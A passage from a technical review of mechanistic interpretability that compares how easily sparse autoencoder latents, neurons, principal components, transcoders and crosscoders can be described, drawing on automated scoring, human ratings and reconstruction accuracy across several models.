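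Labels are also inexact. The "search" latent had perfect scores on fuzzing and detection, yet Quirke and colleagues found instances of the word where it was inactive. A receiver who had only the labels would get those tokens wrong, and the sender would have to transmit corrections. For a vague label, the corrections could take as many bits as the original code. This is especially a problem for principal components. They need no names and hardly any dictionary, but if nobody can write a description that predicts a component's values, its label saves no bits.

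## Are sparse autoencoder latents easier to describe than neurons, principal components and random directions?

SAE latents have mostly been easier to describe than the units researchers used before them. But the size of the advantage varies a lot, as does how carefully researchers prepared the other units before scoring them.

### Four baselines in a small model

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, made the first full comparison. They worked mainly with Pythia-70M, a small open model with six layers and a residual stream of 512 dimensions. For each layer they trained an SAE with 1,024 latents, then scored 150 of its latents and 150 units from each of four baselines. The baselines were random directions, principal components, the stream's own coordinates and independent component analysis (ICA), which looks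 for directions along which the distribution of activity is as far from a bell curve as possible. Activity that is near zero on most tokens and large on a few is very far from a bell curve, so ICA tends to find fairly sparse units even though it doesn't optimize for sparsity directly.

For simulation scoring, GPT-4 read five of the 20 text fragments on which a unit was most active and wrote a description. GPT-3.5 then used the description to guess the unit's activity on five other fragments where the unit was highly active and five random ones, 640 tokens in all.

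The scores are modest in absolute terms. The first five latents in the layer 1 dictionary, which are in no particular order, average 0.31. A latent for the letter W and words beginning with it scored 0.55, while one for legal terms and court cases scored 0.19. Another, which GPT-4 described as "actions performed by a subject or object", scored −0.11, which is worse than an uninformative description would be expected to score.

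In the early layers, the latents still scored far above every baseline, but their lead shrank with depth. By layer 4, ICA did about as well as the SAE, and in the last layer the SAE's advantage was minimal.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest that SAEs may work less well late in a network, or that late units may be harder to describe from the input because they mainly serve to affect the next word. The work by Paulo and colleagues that introduced fuzzing and detection gives some support to the second idea. They forced latents on in Gemma 2 9B, a much larger model, and found that descriptions explained the effect on the model's output better in later layers. Latents with low fuzzing scores also tended to have slightly higher intervention scores. But the latents' ordinary scores didn't decline with depth. They were lowest in the earliest layers and roughly constant after the first few. These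 results cover only latents, so they don't show whether the *lead* over other units shrinks with depth in a large model as it did in Pythia.

### Were the baselines at a disadvantage?

The residual stream's coordinates are not neurons, and Cunningham and colleagues found them no easier to describe than random directions, so it means little for latents to score higher than these coordinates. The results were more mixed in the MLP, where many latents scored higher than the neurons but many others were never active. In a dictionary with twice as many latents as neurons, fewer than half the latents might be active enough to score, so the MLP comparison used a dictionary with the same number of latents as neurons.

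A latent never has negative values, whereas a random direction has them about as often as positive ones. Cunningham and colleagues set the negative values of random directions and stream coordinates to zero. This probably makes those units easier to describe, because a description only has to cover the positive values. But it also discards about half of each unit's activity, and a researcher who wanted to keep the negative values would need a second label for them.

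Even with negative values removed, a random direction is active on about half of all tokens. A latent is active on far fewer because its encoder bias is almost always negative, so the latent stays at zero unless activity along its direction is strong enough to overcome the bias. This removes a lot of noise, and the baselines might be just as easy to describe as latents if they had a similar bias.

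Preliminary experiments on one MLP layer of Pythia-70M, with 2,048 latents and 2,048 neurons, tested whether the bias and ReLU explained the latents' advantage. Adding a bias and a ReLU did not noticeably improve the results for random directions, and improved those for neurons slightly at most. Without their bias, the latents still did much better than both baselines on a mixture of strongly activating and random text. But on random text alone, descriptions of the latents without their bias barely predicted their activations. This suggests that the latents' directions were easier to describe than the baselines' directions, but that the bias also contributed to the latents' advantage.

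In the later paper, Cunningham and colleagues tried a different correction on the residual stream. They kept only the values of the $K$ most active principal components, or ICA directions, on each token, with $K$ equal to the average number of active latents in an SAE for the same layer. This closed only a small fraction of the gap.

If anything, the choice of which principal components to score favored PCA, because the researchers started from the top of the list. In the preliminary MLP experiments, only the first 30 or so of the 2,048 components were highly interpretable, and the rest were no better than neurons. The first 150 components include all of these 30, while 150 drawn at random would include about two. PCA as a whole still did no better than the neurons.

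Scoring on a mixture of strong and random fragments is a more serious problem. In a preliminary test on layer 2 of the residual stream, the raw coordinates scored as well as the latents on the mixture, but the latents scored higher on each type of fragment alone. This happened because some coordinates stay high throughout a passage. For example, a coordinate might be 4, 6, 4 and 6 on four tokens of a passage full of numbers, and 0 on four tokens of another passage. A simulator given the description "numeric text" might guess 5 throughout the first passage and 0 throughout the second. The correlation over all eight tokens is 0.96, but the description explains none of the variation within the first passage.

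Mixed scores can therefore be misleadingly high for a unit that tracks little more than the topic of a passage. They can also be too high for sparse units, because a sparse latent is inactive on most random text and the simulator mainly has to tell its strongest activations from zero. Cunningham and colleagues repeated their comparison with random fragments only. All the scores fell a long way, but the latents still scored higher than the alternatives, especially in the early layers. The researchers suspect that these scores are too low for sparse units, since such a small sample contains few strong activations.

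None of these comparisons held reconstruction accuracy equal across methods. The SAE latents were easier to describe, but together they captured less of the activity. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced the activity at layer 2 with the SAE's reconstruction, perplexity rose from 25 to 40. Keeping all 512 coordinates, or all 512 principal components, would have left it at 25.

In this model, the number of latents had surprisingly little effect on their clarity. Dictionaries with fewer latents than the stream has dimensions scored about as well as larger ones, though their reconstructions were less accurate.

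### A blind rating of real neurons

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) compared latents directly with MLP neurons. They trained a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons, then trained an SAE with 4,096 latents on those neurons' activations.

One latent shows what the SAE can add. It is active mainly on Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active. Among its stronger activations the share is 98%. The neuron whose activity correlates best with this latent responds to a mixture of non-English languages, and Arabic is only a sliver of its activity. Anyone studying the neurons alone would probably not notice that the model handles Arabic separately. (Bricken and colleagues chose this latent partly because Arabic characters are easy to detect by computer, so it is not a typical case.)

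To judge more typical units, one author rated 162 latents and neurons without knowing which were which. He formed a hypothesis about each unit, then scored the unit out of 14, looking at several ranges of activity from weak to strong. The score depended on how confident he was in the hypothesis, how specific it was, whether the active tokens fitted it, and whether the unit made fitting tokens more likely to come next. A score above 8 meant, roughly, that the unit was quite interpretable. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant that he couldn't form a hypothesis.

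That is a very large difference, and it doesn't depend on a language model's ability to write descriptions. But the ratings came from one person, who had helped to write the paper. The blinding may also have been imperfect. On random text, the average latent was at zero on 88% of tokens and the average neuron on 54%, so an experienced rater could perhaps guess whether a unit was a latent or a neuron.

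Automated scoring also found latents easier to describe than neurons. Claude wrote a description of each unit from examples across its full range of activity, then used the description to predict the unit's activity on new text. Its predictions were significantly better for latents than for neurons. Claude also used the descriptions to judge which tokens a unit would make more likely, averaging 74% for latents and 58% for neurons, where guessing would give 50%. This test is useful because the SAE had no access to the model's output during training. Claude sometimes left its reasoning in a description by mistake, which could give the scorer extra clues, but this happened more often for neurons (19%) than for latents (13%), so it can't explain the latents' higher scores.

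The ranking became much less clear when Bricken and colleagues weighted the examples by how often they occur in ordinary text. Many latents then scored close to zero, while the neurons' scores changed less. A typical latent is active on between one token in a thousand and one in a million, so nearly all the weight falls on text where it is inactive. If a latent is active on one token in 10,000, and its description leads to correct predictions on all of those tokens but false positives on one token in 1,000, there are about ten wrong predictions of activity for each correct one.

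Whether this should count against the latent depends on what the description is for. The description is good enough for a person who sees an active latent and wants to know what it means, but poor for someone who wants to replace the latent's values with predictions from its label, because those predictions would include many false alarms. Most autointerp tests use a far higher proportion of active examples than ordinary text contains, so they come closer to measuring the first use.

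A unit can also get a high automated score without showing anything about what a model has learned. Bricken and colleagues shuffled the entries in each of the transformer's weight matrices and trained another SAE on the shuffled model. Its latents had a higher median score for predicting activity than those from the trained model. Many of the shuffled model's latents were trivial to describe because they were active on a single token, such as "file" or "nature". The human ratings still favoured the trained model, and Claude's predictions about the shuffled model's output were no better than chance.

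The scores don't cover two drawbacks of the SAE. It has eight times as many latents as there are neurons, so it needs eight times as many descriptions. Replacing the neurons' activity with the SAE's reconstruction also preserved only 79% of the improvement in loss that the MLP provides. A larger dictionary of 131,072 latents, or 256 per neuron, raised that to 94.5%.

### Neurons made as sparse as latents

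Some of the neurons' trouble could come from having too many of them active at once. A neuron might have a clear meaning when it is among the most active in its layer and be little more than noise the rest of the time. Paulo and colleagues tested this by counting a neuron as active only when it was among the top 32, or the top 256, on a token. Llama 3.1 70B wrote the descriptions and also did the scoring. These are the median scores, where guessing would give about 0.5:

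| Model and units | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, 131,000 latents | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 16,000 latents | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Gemma 2 9B, top 32 neurons | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 2 9B, top 256 neurons | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 262,000 latents, residual stream | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 262,000 latents, MLP | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, top 32 neurons | 0.55 | 0.53 |
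| Llama 3.1 8B, top 256 neurons | 0.54 | 0.53 |

Making the neurons sparser raised their scores slightly, but they still scored far below the SAE latents. The comparison with the top 32 neurons is reasonably well matched on sparsity, since the larger Gemma SAEs had between 30 and 66 active latents per token, depending on the layer. In Llama, the neurons scored about the same as a randomly initialised SAE, which got 0.55 on fuzzing and 0.54 on detection.

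Other differences in the set-up had effects too small to explain the gap between latents and neurons. Reducing the Gemma dictionary from 131,000 latents to 16,000 lowered the fuzzing score by 0.03. Moving from the residual stream to the MLP in Llama lowered it by 0.02. Writing descriptions from only the strongest examples, rather than the whole range, lowered the Gemma latents' score by 0.04. The smaller Gemma dictionary still scored 0.11 higher than the top 32 neurons, and the gap in Llama was more than twice as large.

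The cut-off may still be unfair to neurons. Both models have gated MLPs, in which a neuron can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive. Keeping only the largest positive values discards the strong negative ones, while ignoring the sign forces a single description to cover two kinds of activity that may have nothing in common. Scoring each sign as a separate unit would be a better test. It would double the number of neuron descriptions, which is quite reasonable when the dictionary they are compared with has 131,000 latents.

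These scores also depend on a language model's ability to describe a pattern in a sentence. Paulo and Belrose (2026) removed the need for a description in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*. They showed people five short passages, four on which a latent was active and one on which it wasn't, and asked which was the odd one out. Across 105 latents from SmolLM2-135M, people were right 64% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. They were right 78% of the time when the active passages came from the strongest part of the latent's range. People scored above 80% on a third of the latents and below 30% on one in seven.

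So most of the latents have a pattern that people can see without a label, but the pattern gets weaker as the latent's activation does. A test that uses only the strongest examples overstates how clear a latent is. It would probably overstate a neuron's clarity even more, because many polysemantic neurons seem to have one meaning until someone examines their weaker activations, as Bricken and colleagues point out. Paulo and Belrose applied their test only to SAEs and skip transcoders. Running it on neurons would show whether they lack a clear pattern or have patterns that are hard to put into words.

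### Methods that outscored an SAE

SAE latents have not always been the easiest to describe. In *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) kept the linear decoder of an ordinary SAE but gave it a stronger encoder with an extra hidden layer of 8,448 units. They call this the "MLP" method, but it is unrelated to the model's own MLP neurons. They trained it and an ordinary SAE, each with 16,896 latents, on the residual stream at layer 9 of GPT-2 small, using the same 406 million tokens.

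GPT-4o described 500 latents from each dictionary and then tried to pick out the passages where they were active. The F1 score combines the share of its picks that were right with the share of active passages it found. The median F1 was 0.83 for the stronger encoder and about 0.6 for the ordinary SAE.

The stronger encoder achieved this with a slightly lower error than the ordinary SAE (0.055 against 0.061, in normalised units) and fewer active latents (31 against 36). With 7 bits for each strength, as in the earlier GPT-2 calculation, its codes take about 655 bits per token and the ordinary SAE's take about 750. These totals leave out the encoder, so they don't count its extra layer.

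The reason an extra encoder layer produces clearer latents is less certain. An ordinary encoder computes all 16,896 latents from weighted sums of the same 768 numbers, so the sums can't all vary independently. O'Neill and colleagues prove, in an idealised setting, that such an encoder can't always identify the right set of active latents, even when a slower search could. An extra layer can take combinations into account and make fewer of these mistakes.

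O'Neill and colleagues also trained a dictionary with a slower method that searches for each token's active latents in 100 steps, and it scored about the same as the ordinary SAE. If finding the active latents more accurately fully explained the stronger encoder's lead, the slower method should have done at least as well as that encoder. They blame poor tuning, and say that the stronger encoder's lead needs further investigation. Their test also used only each latent's most active examples, where latents look clearest. The result is promising, but it comes from one layer of one model.

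Even if the result holds up, a strong encoder might find structure in the activity that the network cannot use. Bricken and colleagues chose a simple encoder for this reason. O'Neill and colleagues think this restriction goes too far, since the activity they decode is already the product of many rounds of attention and MLP computation. Bricken and colleagues' objection is about whether the network uses the latents, and it doesn't make the latents any harder to describe.

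O'Neill and colleagues also report a 2023 finding by Klindt and others that *k-means* beat SAEs on quantitative measures of interpretability in vision models. K-means sorts activation vectors into a fixed number of clusters and represents each vector by the centre of its cluster. The clusters effectively form a dictionary in which exactly one unit is active at a time.

K-means clusters might be easy to interpret because each one stands for a whole group of similar activations, and nobody has to work out how it combines with others. But k-means assigns each activation to a single cluster, so it can't represent combinations of properties efficiently. If a model represents ten languages and ten subjects, an SAE could in principle use 20 latents and activate two at a time, while k-means would need 100 clusters to cover every pair. A third property with ten values would raise that to 1,000 clusters.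 K-means may therefore produce clearer units and still be a poor way to describe a language model, where a single token can have dozens of active latents.

### Where principal components stand now

The evidence that latents are easier to describe than neurons is fairly strong, because it includes both human ratings and automated scores and covers models of very different sizes. The evidence on principal components is more limited and comes mainly from the 2023 scores on Pythia-70M, where PCA did clearly worse than the SAE in the early layers. ICA was the best baseline in those tests and matched the SAE by layer 4, so it is probably the one most worth retesting on a larger model.

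Much later work compares SAEs with each other. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) introduces and evaluates more than 200 SAEs of seven designs, trained on Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M. It includes an autointerp score but notes that such scores often fail to separate the designs. On this measure, SAEs tend to differ much less from each other than from neurons.

They therefore added tests that don't involve descriptions. In *sparse probing*, a researcher picks a known concept, such as positive sentiment, and finds the latent whose average activity differs most between texts with and without it. The score is how well that latent classifies new texts. The best overall results came from ReLU SAEs with more than 200 active latents per token, which is denser than most researchers would choose. So the sparsest units are not always the best detectors of a concept. The test would work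 just as well on neurons and principal components, because it needs only their values.

Karvonen and colleagues also measure *feature absorption*, which can make a plausible description wrong. A latent might be active on 95% of words that start with S but not on the other 5%, because more specific latents are active on those words instead. The description "words that start with S" would still score well, but a reader couldn't guess the exceptions from it. Training for sparsity encourages absorption, since one specific latent can be active in place of two. Principal components aren't trained for sparsity, so their descriptions are less likely to fail in this way, though the components may be hard to describe at all.

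Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues (2026) compared an SAE with PCA in *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model*. They studied a transformer that estimates the direction of neutrinos from flashes of light in a detector under the Antarctic ice. The model summarises each event in 256 numbers. An SAE trained on these summaries, with 1,024 latents, had one latent for bright, clean events and another for dim events dominated by less reliable signals. The same structure appeared in PCA's tenth component, but that single direction covered both kinds of event.

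The difference they report between the methods is real, but it doesn't obviously favour the SAE. Clean events in their data also tend to be brighter, and they describe the two properties as one strongly correlated axis. A principal component can represent such an axis with positive values at one end and negative values at the other. SAE latents can't be negative, so an SAE needs two, one for each end. Each latent is easier to label, but the component needs only one label if the reader understands that it is a scale. The latent for unreliable signals passed all of their checks in only one of four training runs, although similar latents appeared in the others. If they had set the component's negative values to zero, as Cunningham and colleagues did with random directions, it would have looked like a unit for only one kind of event.

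## Do transcoders and skip transcoders beat sparse autoencoders?

Neurons and principal components were fairly weak competition for SAEs. Transcoders are stronger competition, because they have the same form as SAEs and researchers train them in much the same way. On automated tests, transcoder latents have been easier to describe than SAE latents, but studies disagree about whether transcoders are also more accurate. Skip transcoders have been both easier to describe and more accurate than SAEs, but they were helped by an extra component that the SAEs lacked.

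### The first comparison

In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) made the first detailed study of transcoders, an idea others had already suggested. They wanted to trace circuits, the chains of units that lead from a prompt to a prediction. Suppose an SAE latent for Polish surnames before an MLP helps activate another latent after the MLP. The influence passes through thousands of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so its strength changes from one input to the next. A researcher who measures it on one prompt can't tell from that whether English surnames would have the same effect on another prompt.

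A transcoder takes the place of those neurons. The direct contribution of latent $i$ to latent $j$ in a later layer, on the same token, is then

$$z_i\,(d_i \cdot e_j),$$

where $d_i$ is the direction that latent $i$ writes and $e_j$ is the direction that latent $j$ reads. Only $z_i$ depends on the input. The dot product comes from the weights, so a researcher can calculate it once for all inputs. Using such connections, Dunefsky and colleagues worked out the meaning of a latent in GPT-2 small without looking at any text on which it was active. They guessed that it responded to semicolons in citations, and its strongest examples included "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)".

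They also compared transcoder latents with neurons on prompts such as "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", where the model has to continue with a later year. They kept only the few units in layer 10 whose activity varied most across such prompts. With fewer than 24 units, the transcoder latents preserved this behaviour better than the neurons did. Adding the 24th latent made the results sharply worse, and even the whole transcoder did not fully match the original model.

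These advantages would matter little if transcoders were much less accurate than SAEs. Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders and SAEs that reconstruct the MLP output on GPT-2 small, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B, using ReLU latents and several strengths of sparsity penalty. At equal L0, the transcoders increased the model's loss by the same amount as the SAEs or by less, and the difference seemed to grow with model size. But because they lacked compute, the researchers tuned the learning rate only on transcoders, so better-tuned SAEs might have done as well.

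"Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits" used a blind test to compare 50 transcoder latents with 50 SAE latents from layer 15 of Pythia-410M, based on the text that activated each one most. A clear pattern appeared in 41 of the transcoder latents and 38 of the SAE latents, a difference that could easily be due to chance. However, 16 of the interpretable SAE latents seemed to respond to a single token regardless of context, compared with six of the interpretable transcoder latents. Such latents are easy to describe but reveal little about what a layer computes, so the overall count may understate the transcoder's advantage.

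The SAE in this blind test reconstructed the MLP's *input*, unlike the SAEs in the accuracy test. Dunefsky and colleagues chose this SAE because a transcoder's encoder also reads the input, and the encoder alone determines when a latent is active.

### Clearer latents and a skip connection

In 2025, Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose repeated the comparison with TopK dictionaries and automated scoring. They trained SAEs, transcoders and skip transcoders on the same model and data, with $k$ between 32 and 128, and scored about 500 latents. All three types of dictionary had to rebuild the MLP output. These are the results for Pythia-160M at $k = 32$:

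| Dictionary | Fuzzing score | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|
| SAE | 74.6% | 1.10% |
| Transcoder | 85.4% | 1.23% |
| Skip transcoder | 86.4% | 0.73% |

A lead of 11 points on fuzzing is large, since making an SAE eight times wider raised the score by only three points in the 2024 tests on Gemma 2 9B. But the plain transcoder was slightly less accurate than the SAE, so neither beats the other on both scales. The skip transcoder beats both. Its clarity comes from being a transcoder, since adding the skip connection changed the fuzzing score by only one point, which could easily be noise. The skip connection did improve accuracy, cutting the plain transcoder's increase in loss by about 40%.

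A plain transcoder's linear maps have a rank of at most 32 here, and the skip matrix, whose rank can reach 768, was meant to make up for that. Quirke and colleagues explain that the matrix starts at zero, so an untrained skip transcoder returns the same output for every token, as an untrained plain one does.

The three dictionaries were much closer on tests that don't use written descriptions, with similar scores on sparse probing and feature absorption. So although transcoder latents are easier for a language model to describe, there is little sign that they are better at detecting the concepts researchers already have in mind.

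### Does the task or the input make the difference?

A transcoder has a different training task from an SAE on the MLP output, and its encoder reads the MLP's input instead of its output. Either difference could explain the higher fuzzing scores. The MLP's input carries information from earlier layers about the token and its context, while its output is only that layer's update, which may have more to do with the next word. Since fuzzing tests for patterns in the input text, it could favour latents that read the MLP's input, whatever their training task.

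Dunefsky and colleagues' blind test somewhat supports this explanation. Their SAE also read the MLP's input, and the difference in clarity nearly disappeared. But the test was small and used only the strongest activations, so it can't rule out a moderate advantage for transcoders. A better test would be to train an SAE on the MLP input of Pythia-160M and score it with the same explainer and scorer. If it also got about 85% on fuzzing, the advantage would come from the input, not the task. Transcoders would still be more useful for studying the MLP, because an SAE trained on the input doesn't show what the layer adds.

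Because a transcoder reads the MLP's input, it can also copy individual neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) examined 13 open transcoders and found many latents that read and write nearly the same directions as a single neuron. In late layers, these latents typically account for about half of all latent activations or more. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the typical such latent was active about a third as often as its neuron. The latent could be easier to describe than the neuron if the transcoder drops the neuron's weaker and more confusing activations. An SAE on the MLP output can learn the direction a neuron writes, but its encoder doesn't receive the vector that activates the neuron.

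None of these results show that transcoders beat residual-stream SAEs, which many researchers use. A residual-stream SAE reconstructs everything that earlier layers have written, including the output of attention, while a transcoder approximates one MLP. The increases in loss they cause are not comparable either, because replacing the residual stream affects more of the model than replacing one MLP's output. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) trained SAEs throughout Google's Gemma 2 models and found that residual-stream SAEs increased the loss more than MLP-output SAEs, even though both left a similar share of the variance unexplained.

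### What the skip connection costs

The skip connection adds few parameters. Pythia-160M has 768 dimensions, so the skip matrix has $768^2$, or about 590,000, entries. The encoder and decoder for 32,768 latents have $2 \times 32{,}768 \times 768$, or about 50 million. The skip matrix therefore adds about 1.2%, as many parameters as 384 more latents would. A plain transcoder with 384 more latents would probably be hardly any more accurate, so the skip connection's benefit probably doesn't come from the number of parameters it adds.

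Each latent is inactive on nearly all tokens, but the skip transcoder's matrix is dense and contributes on every token. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose left it uninterpreted. One could interpret it by splitting it into simple parts that each read one direction and write another, but there could be as many as 768 of these, all in use on every token. If they counted as units, the skip transcoder's L0 would be up to 800 instead of 32. Many of the parts might be small enough to drop, and a matrix of much lower rank might work almost as well, but then the comparison should include its rank beside $k$.

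Someone can calculate the output $\hat y$ of an SAE or a plain transcoder from the active latents and their strengths. With 15 bits to identify each of the 32 active latents and 7 bits for its strength, this information takes $32 \times (7 + 15) = 704$ bits per token. For a skip transcoder, they also need the layer's input $x$. Sending its 768 numbers at 8 bits each takes 6,144 bits, almost nine times as many.

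Counting the bits needed to send $x$ is reasonable if the aim is to explain one MLP on its own. If the aim is to explain the whole network layer by layer, the receiver may already have $x$ from the explanation of the earlier layers. Then the only extra bits are those for the matrix itself, about 4.7 million compared with 201 million for the decoder. But any error in the explanation of $x$ also passes through the matrix, and tests that use the true $x$ don't measure this.

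The skip connection causes less trouble in circuit analysis because it is linear. Leaving aside normalisation, the influence of latent $i$ on latent $j$ through an intervening skip matrix is $z_i\,(e_j \cdot W_{\text{skip}}\,d_i)$. The part in brackets depends only on the weights, so a researcher can measure how much influence goes through the matrix even without a description of what it does.

In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) trained transcoders with and without a skip connection on the newer Gemma 3 models. The skip connection reduced the unexplained variance at a given L0. They argue that it can carry forward information that earlier layers have already represented, leaving the latents to describe what is new or nonlinear. When they traced a circuit in the 1B model for one prompt, fewer latents accounted for a given share of the total influence on the model's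 prediction with the skip connection than without it. However, this measure counts only latents, so the explanation can look simpler partly because the skip connection performs some of the computation.

A lower reconstruction error doesn't guarantee more faithful predictions. Shabalin and Piotrowski replaced the MLPs in Gemma 3 4B with only their most active neurons and a learned linear correction. Adding a skip connection made the reconstruction more accurate but did not reduce the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's predicted probabilities moved. In Pythia-160M, the skip connection clearly improved predictions. One possible reason is that the neurons in Gemma already had a linear correction, trained partly to preserve the predictions. Whatever the reason, the drop in unexplained variance in Gemma is weaker evidence for skip connections than the lower loss in Pythia.

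### Giving the SAE the same help

Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose gave the extra matrix to transcoders but not to SAEs. A fairer control would be an SAE with the same affine map from the MLP's input:

$$\hat y = W_{\text{dec}}\, z(y) + W_{\text{skip}}\, x + b.$$

The encoder would still compute the latents from the output $y$, as in any SAE, but the latents would only have to reconstruct the part of $y$ that the linear map missed. The map has to take $x$ as its input, because a map from $y$ could copy $y$ and leave nothing for the latents to reconstruct.

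If the matrix helped the SAE as much as it helped the transcoder, the SAE's increase in loss would fall from 1.10% to between 0.60% and 0.65%. The SAE would then be more accurate than the skip transcoder, whose increase is 0.73%, but probably still harder to describe. The matrix might well help the SAE less, since an SAE already receives the output it has to rebuild as its input. Without testing an SAE with the matrix, we can't tell whether skip transcoders do better because they are transcoders or because they have a skip connection.

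Testing the affine map without latents would also help. If a linear function of $x$ already recovers most of the MLP's effect on the model's predictions, the latents explain only the remainder, and their descriptions cover less of the layer than the final accuracy suggests.

Another option is to make the linear part sparse. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a proposal to replace a transcoder's latents with a mixture of low-rank linear maps, each active on only some inputs. A researcher could then try to describe when each map is active, which is impossible with a skip matrix because it is active on every input.

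### Other comparisons of accuracy

Results for plain transcoders already conflicted before skip transcoders were introduced. Lieberum and colleagues compared transcoders with SAEs on the MLP outputs of Gemma 2 2B, using JumpReLU for both. At the same L0, the transcoders increased the loss more than the SAEs did, the opposite of Dunefsky and colleagues' result. Lieberum and colleagues trained both the same way, with two exceptions. Because a transcoder's input and output lie in different spaces, they did not initialize its encoder as a copy of its decoder or subtract a bias from its input.

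*DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) extended the comparison to FLUX.1[schnell], a transformer that generates images from text. Its early blocks process the text and the image with separate MLPs. The researchers tested both kinds of MLP in three blocks, and trained three SAEs and three transcoders for each of the six settings. At matched L0, the transcoders had a similar or modestly lower reconstruction error in all six. The test did not measure how the reconstructions affected the finished images, or whether the transcoders' latents were easier to describe.

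This comparison is better controlled in one respect than the one with skip transcoders. Mazur and colleagues gave both their transcoders and their SAEs an extra input, the current step of the denoising process. Without it, the transcoders for text had twice the error or needed several times as many active latents. If only the transcoders had received it, their advantage might have looked much larger.

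Transcoders beat SAEs most clearly on an unusual five-layer language model, trained on simple stories, in which only eight of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP could be active on a token (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026, *Sparse Transformer*). The researchers trained an SAE and a transcoder on one layer, each with 8,192 latents and eight active at a time. The transcoder's normalised error was 0.010, against 0.038 for the SAE, and its latents were also closer to the model's neurons. Transcoders stayed ahead when the researchers changed the number of active latents or the method of enforcing sparsity.

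This model suits a transcoder especially well because its MLP works in the same way as one. The MLP multiplies the input by a matrix and keeps the eight largest values, so a transcoder could reproduce it exactly. Korznikov and colleagues point out that an SAE could in principle be accurate too, since every output is a sum of eight directions from a fixed list. They attribute the gap to the transcoder having to imitate the computation. A simpler explanation is that the SAE's encoder has to infer from the 256 numbers in the output which eight of the 8,192 directions were added together. O'Neill and colleagues showed that this can be too hard for a one-layer encoder. The transcoder avoids the problem because it receives the same input that the MLP uses to select its neurons. Access to the input may help less with an ordinary MLP, where far more neurons are active.

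Setting the results side by side suggests a reason for the disagreement:

| Model | Sparsity method | Measure of accuracy | More accurate at equal sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, Pythia-410M, Pythia-1.4B | ReLU with a penalty | Increase in loss | Transcoder, or a tie |
| FLUX.1[schnell] | ReLU with a penalty | Reconstruction error | Transcoder, or a tie |
| Five-layer model with sparse MLPs | TopK | Reconstruction error | Transcoder |
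| Pythia-160M, $k = 32$ | TopK | Increase in loss | SAE, narrowly |
| Gemma 2 2B | JumpReLU | Increase in loss | SAE |

Apart from the model with sparse MLPs, transcoders did better with the older sparsity method and SAEs did better with the newer ones. One possible explanation Lieberum and colleagues gave for their result is that JumpReLU might improve SAEs more than transcoders. They also suggested that transcoders might work less well on larger models or gated MLPs, that other training differences might matter, and that one of the implementations might contain an error. Gating can't be the whole explanation, because the SAE was also slightly ahead on Pythia-160M, which has ordinary MLPs. Five comparisons on such different models can't isolate the cause. Training both types of dictionary with each sparsity method, on the same layer of one model, would be a much stronger test.

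Lieberum and colleagues tested only plain transcoders, so the reversal in Gemma 2 doesn't contradict the result for skip transcoders in Pythia-160M. A skip connection might have undone the reversal. *Gemma Scope 2* doesn't settle this, because its test of the skip connection compares transcoders only with each other, not with sparse autoencoders.

### When a tie is enough

If accuracy is about equal, the choice may depend on whether a researcher needs to trace connections through an MLP. Mazur and colleagues tested how useful such connections are for fixing a common failure in image models. FLUX.1[schnell] often draws a red stop sign when asked for a white one. Suppressing a latent for red raised the share of images with the requested colour from 36% to 56% across eight prompts of this kind.

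They then suppressed three more latents and compared several ways of choosing them. Latents chosen by tracing connections to the red latent gave the requested colour in 82% of images. Latents chosen because they tended to be active at the same time as the red latent gave it in 77%, and the difference was not statistically significant. Choosing latents by when they are active works equally well with an SAE, so by this measure the transcoder's ability to trace connections added little. Tracing did reduce the damage, with 14% of images losing the object instead of 22%. On two other image models, tracing did better by about 19 and 24 percentage points, although an AI model judged those images instead of a person.

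## Do units that span several layers earn their extra cost?

An SAE or a transcoder describes one layer. But the residual stream carries much of its content from layer to layer, so separate dictionaries for neighbouring layers tend to learn many of the same latents. Crosscoders and cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) replace each set of near-copies with a single latent, which needs only one label but has a separate decoder vector for every layer it writes to.

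Lindsey and colleagues illustrate the appeal of crosscoders with a hypothetical circuit in which later MLPs combine two features already in the residual stream into a third, and all three persist. Separate SAEs would use 13 latents, and most of the connections between them would only show that a feature was still present. An ideal crosscoder would use three latents. Shared latents might also help when several layers each compute part of a feature, because no single layer's dictionary would contain all of it.

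### The break-even point

If each of GPT-2 small's 12 layers has its own SAE with 25,000 latents and an L0 of 65, describing one token at every layer takes 780 active latents. At 21.6 bits per latent, the full description takes about 16,900 bits.

A crosscoder of the same width needs a dictionary as large as those of the 12 SAEs combined, so it saves bits only if it can reach the same accuracy with fewer than 780 active latents. If each active crosscoder latent replaces two SAE latents on average, 390 are enough and the code is half as long. The crosscoder saves no bits if most concepts belong to a single layer.

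A dictionary of 25,000 latents may be too small for 12 layers, since the SAEs have 300,000 in total. A crosscoder with 300,000 latents needs 18.2 bits to identify each active one, which lowers the break-even point to about 670. The dictionary itself adds about 74 bits per token when spread over 300 million tokens, so the number of active latents still matters far more than the dictionary does.

Sharing a latent across layers can also reduce accuracy. If a concept fades after layer 4 in some sentences but lasts until layer 12 in others, one latent with a single value per token can't represent both patterns accurately. The crosscoder then needs a second latent, or its reconstruction will have some error.

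### One crosscoder or 18 autoencoders

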